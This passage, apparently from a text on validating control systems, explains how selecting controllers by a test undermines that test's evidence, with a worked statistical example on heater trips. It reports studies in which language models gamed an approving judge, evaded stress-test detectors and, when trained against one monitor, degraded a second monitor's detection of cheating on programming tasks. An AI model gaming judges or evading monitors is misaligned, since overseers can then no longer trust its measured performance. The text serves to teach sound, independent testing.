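Once engineers use a test to choose between controllers, passing it stops being independent evidence. Suppose they try 20 tunings of the vessel's controller, each of which trips the heater in 5 per cent of set-point changes, and test every tuning on 50 changes. Each tuning has an 8 per cent chance of recording no trips, but there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The engineers would probably select that tuning and might conclude from the 3/N rule that its trip rate is at most 6 per cent. The rule doesn't justify this conclusion, because it holds only if they chose the controller before seeing its results. In 50 new changes, the selected tuning would have a 92 per cent chance of tripping the heater at least once.

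Counterexamples from stress tests can also be used in training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses falsification to train ship-steering policies and also evaluates them on falsification scenarios. Training on failures is a sensible way to improve a policy, but success on the training scenarios shows only that the policy has learned to handle them. The final test therefore needs new scenarios, preferably from a different search method.

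*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes less obvious ways for information to leak from a test. Even if the optimiser sees only an overall result, that result influences the outcome if people repeatedly use it to decide which version to keep or when to stop. Wahi recommends a final set of tests that nobody has used in development.

New test cases and new measuring methods also give different kinds of independence. In Wahi's example, a revised prompt for a language model system raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. New cases scored by the same judge would not have exposed this. Likewise, new feed disturbances on the vessel don't expose a policy that cools the sensor if the same sensor measures the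 result. A second thermometer doesn't expose poor recovery from a disturbance if the test contains only set-point changes.

Detectors lose accuracy when a system optimises against them. Akter and colleagues told language models how the stress test worked and trained them to keep gaming a judge while evading the test. Precision fell from 74.2 to 65.9 per cent and recall from 78.6 to 68.7 per cent.

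A monitor can become less reliable even if it isn't used in training. In 2026 experiments on a small language model that could cheat at programming tasks, training against one monitor sometimes made a second monitor worse at telling cheating from honest work. In other runs, the second monitor still rated cheating as more suspicious than honest work, but its ratings fell so far that a threshold set before training would have missed much of the cheating. The effect varied with the pair of monitors, and the experiments covered one model and one type of task.

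These results come from language models and don't show how often the same thing happens in control systems. The mechanism is plausible in a plant, though, wherever two measurements share a weakness. If training penalises high readings on one thermometer, a policy might learn to send cold feed past it. A second thermometer beside the first would then also read low, even though the policy never received its reading. The second thermometer therefore has to be somewhere the cold feed doesn't reach.
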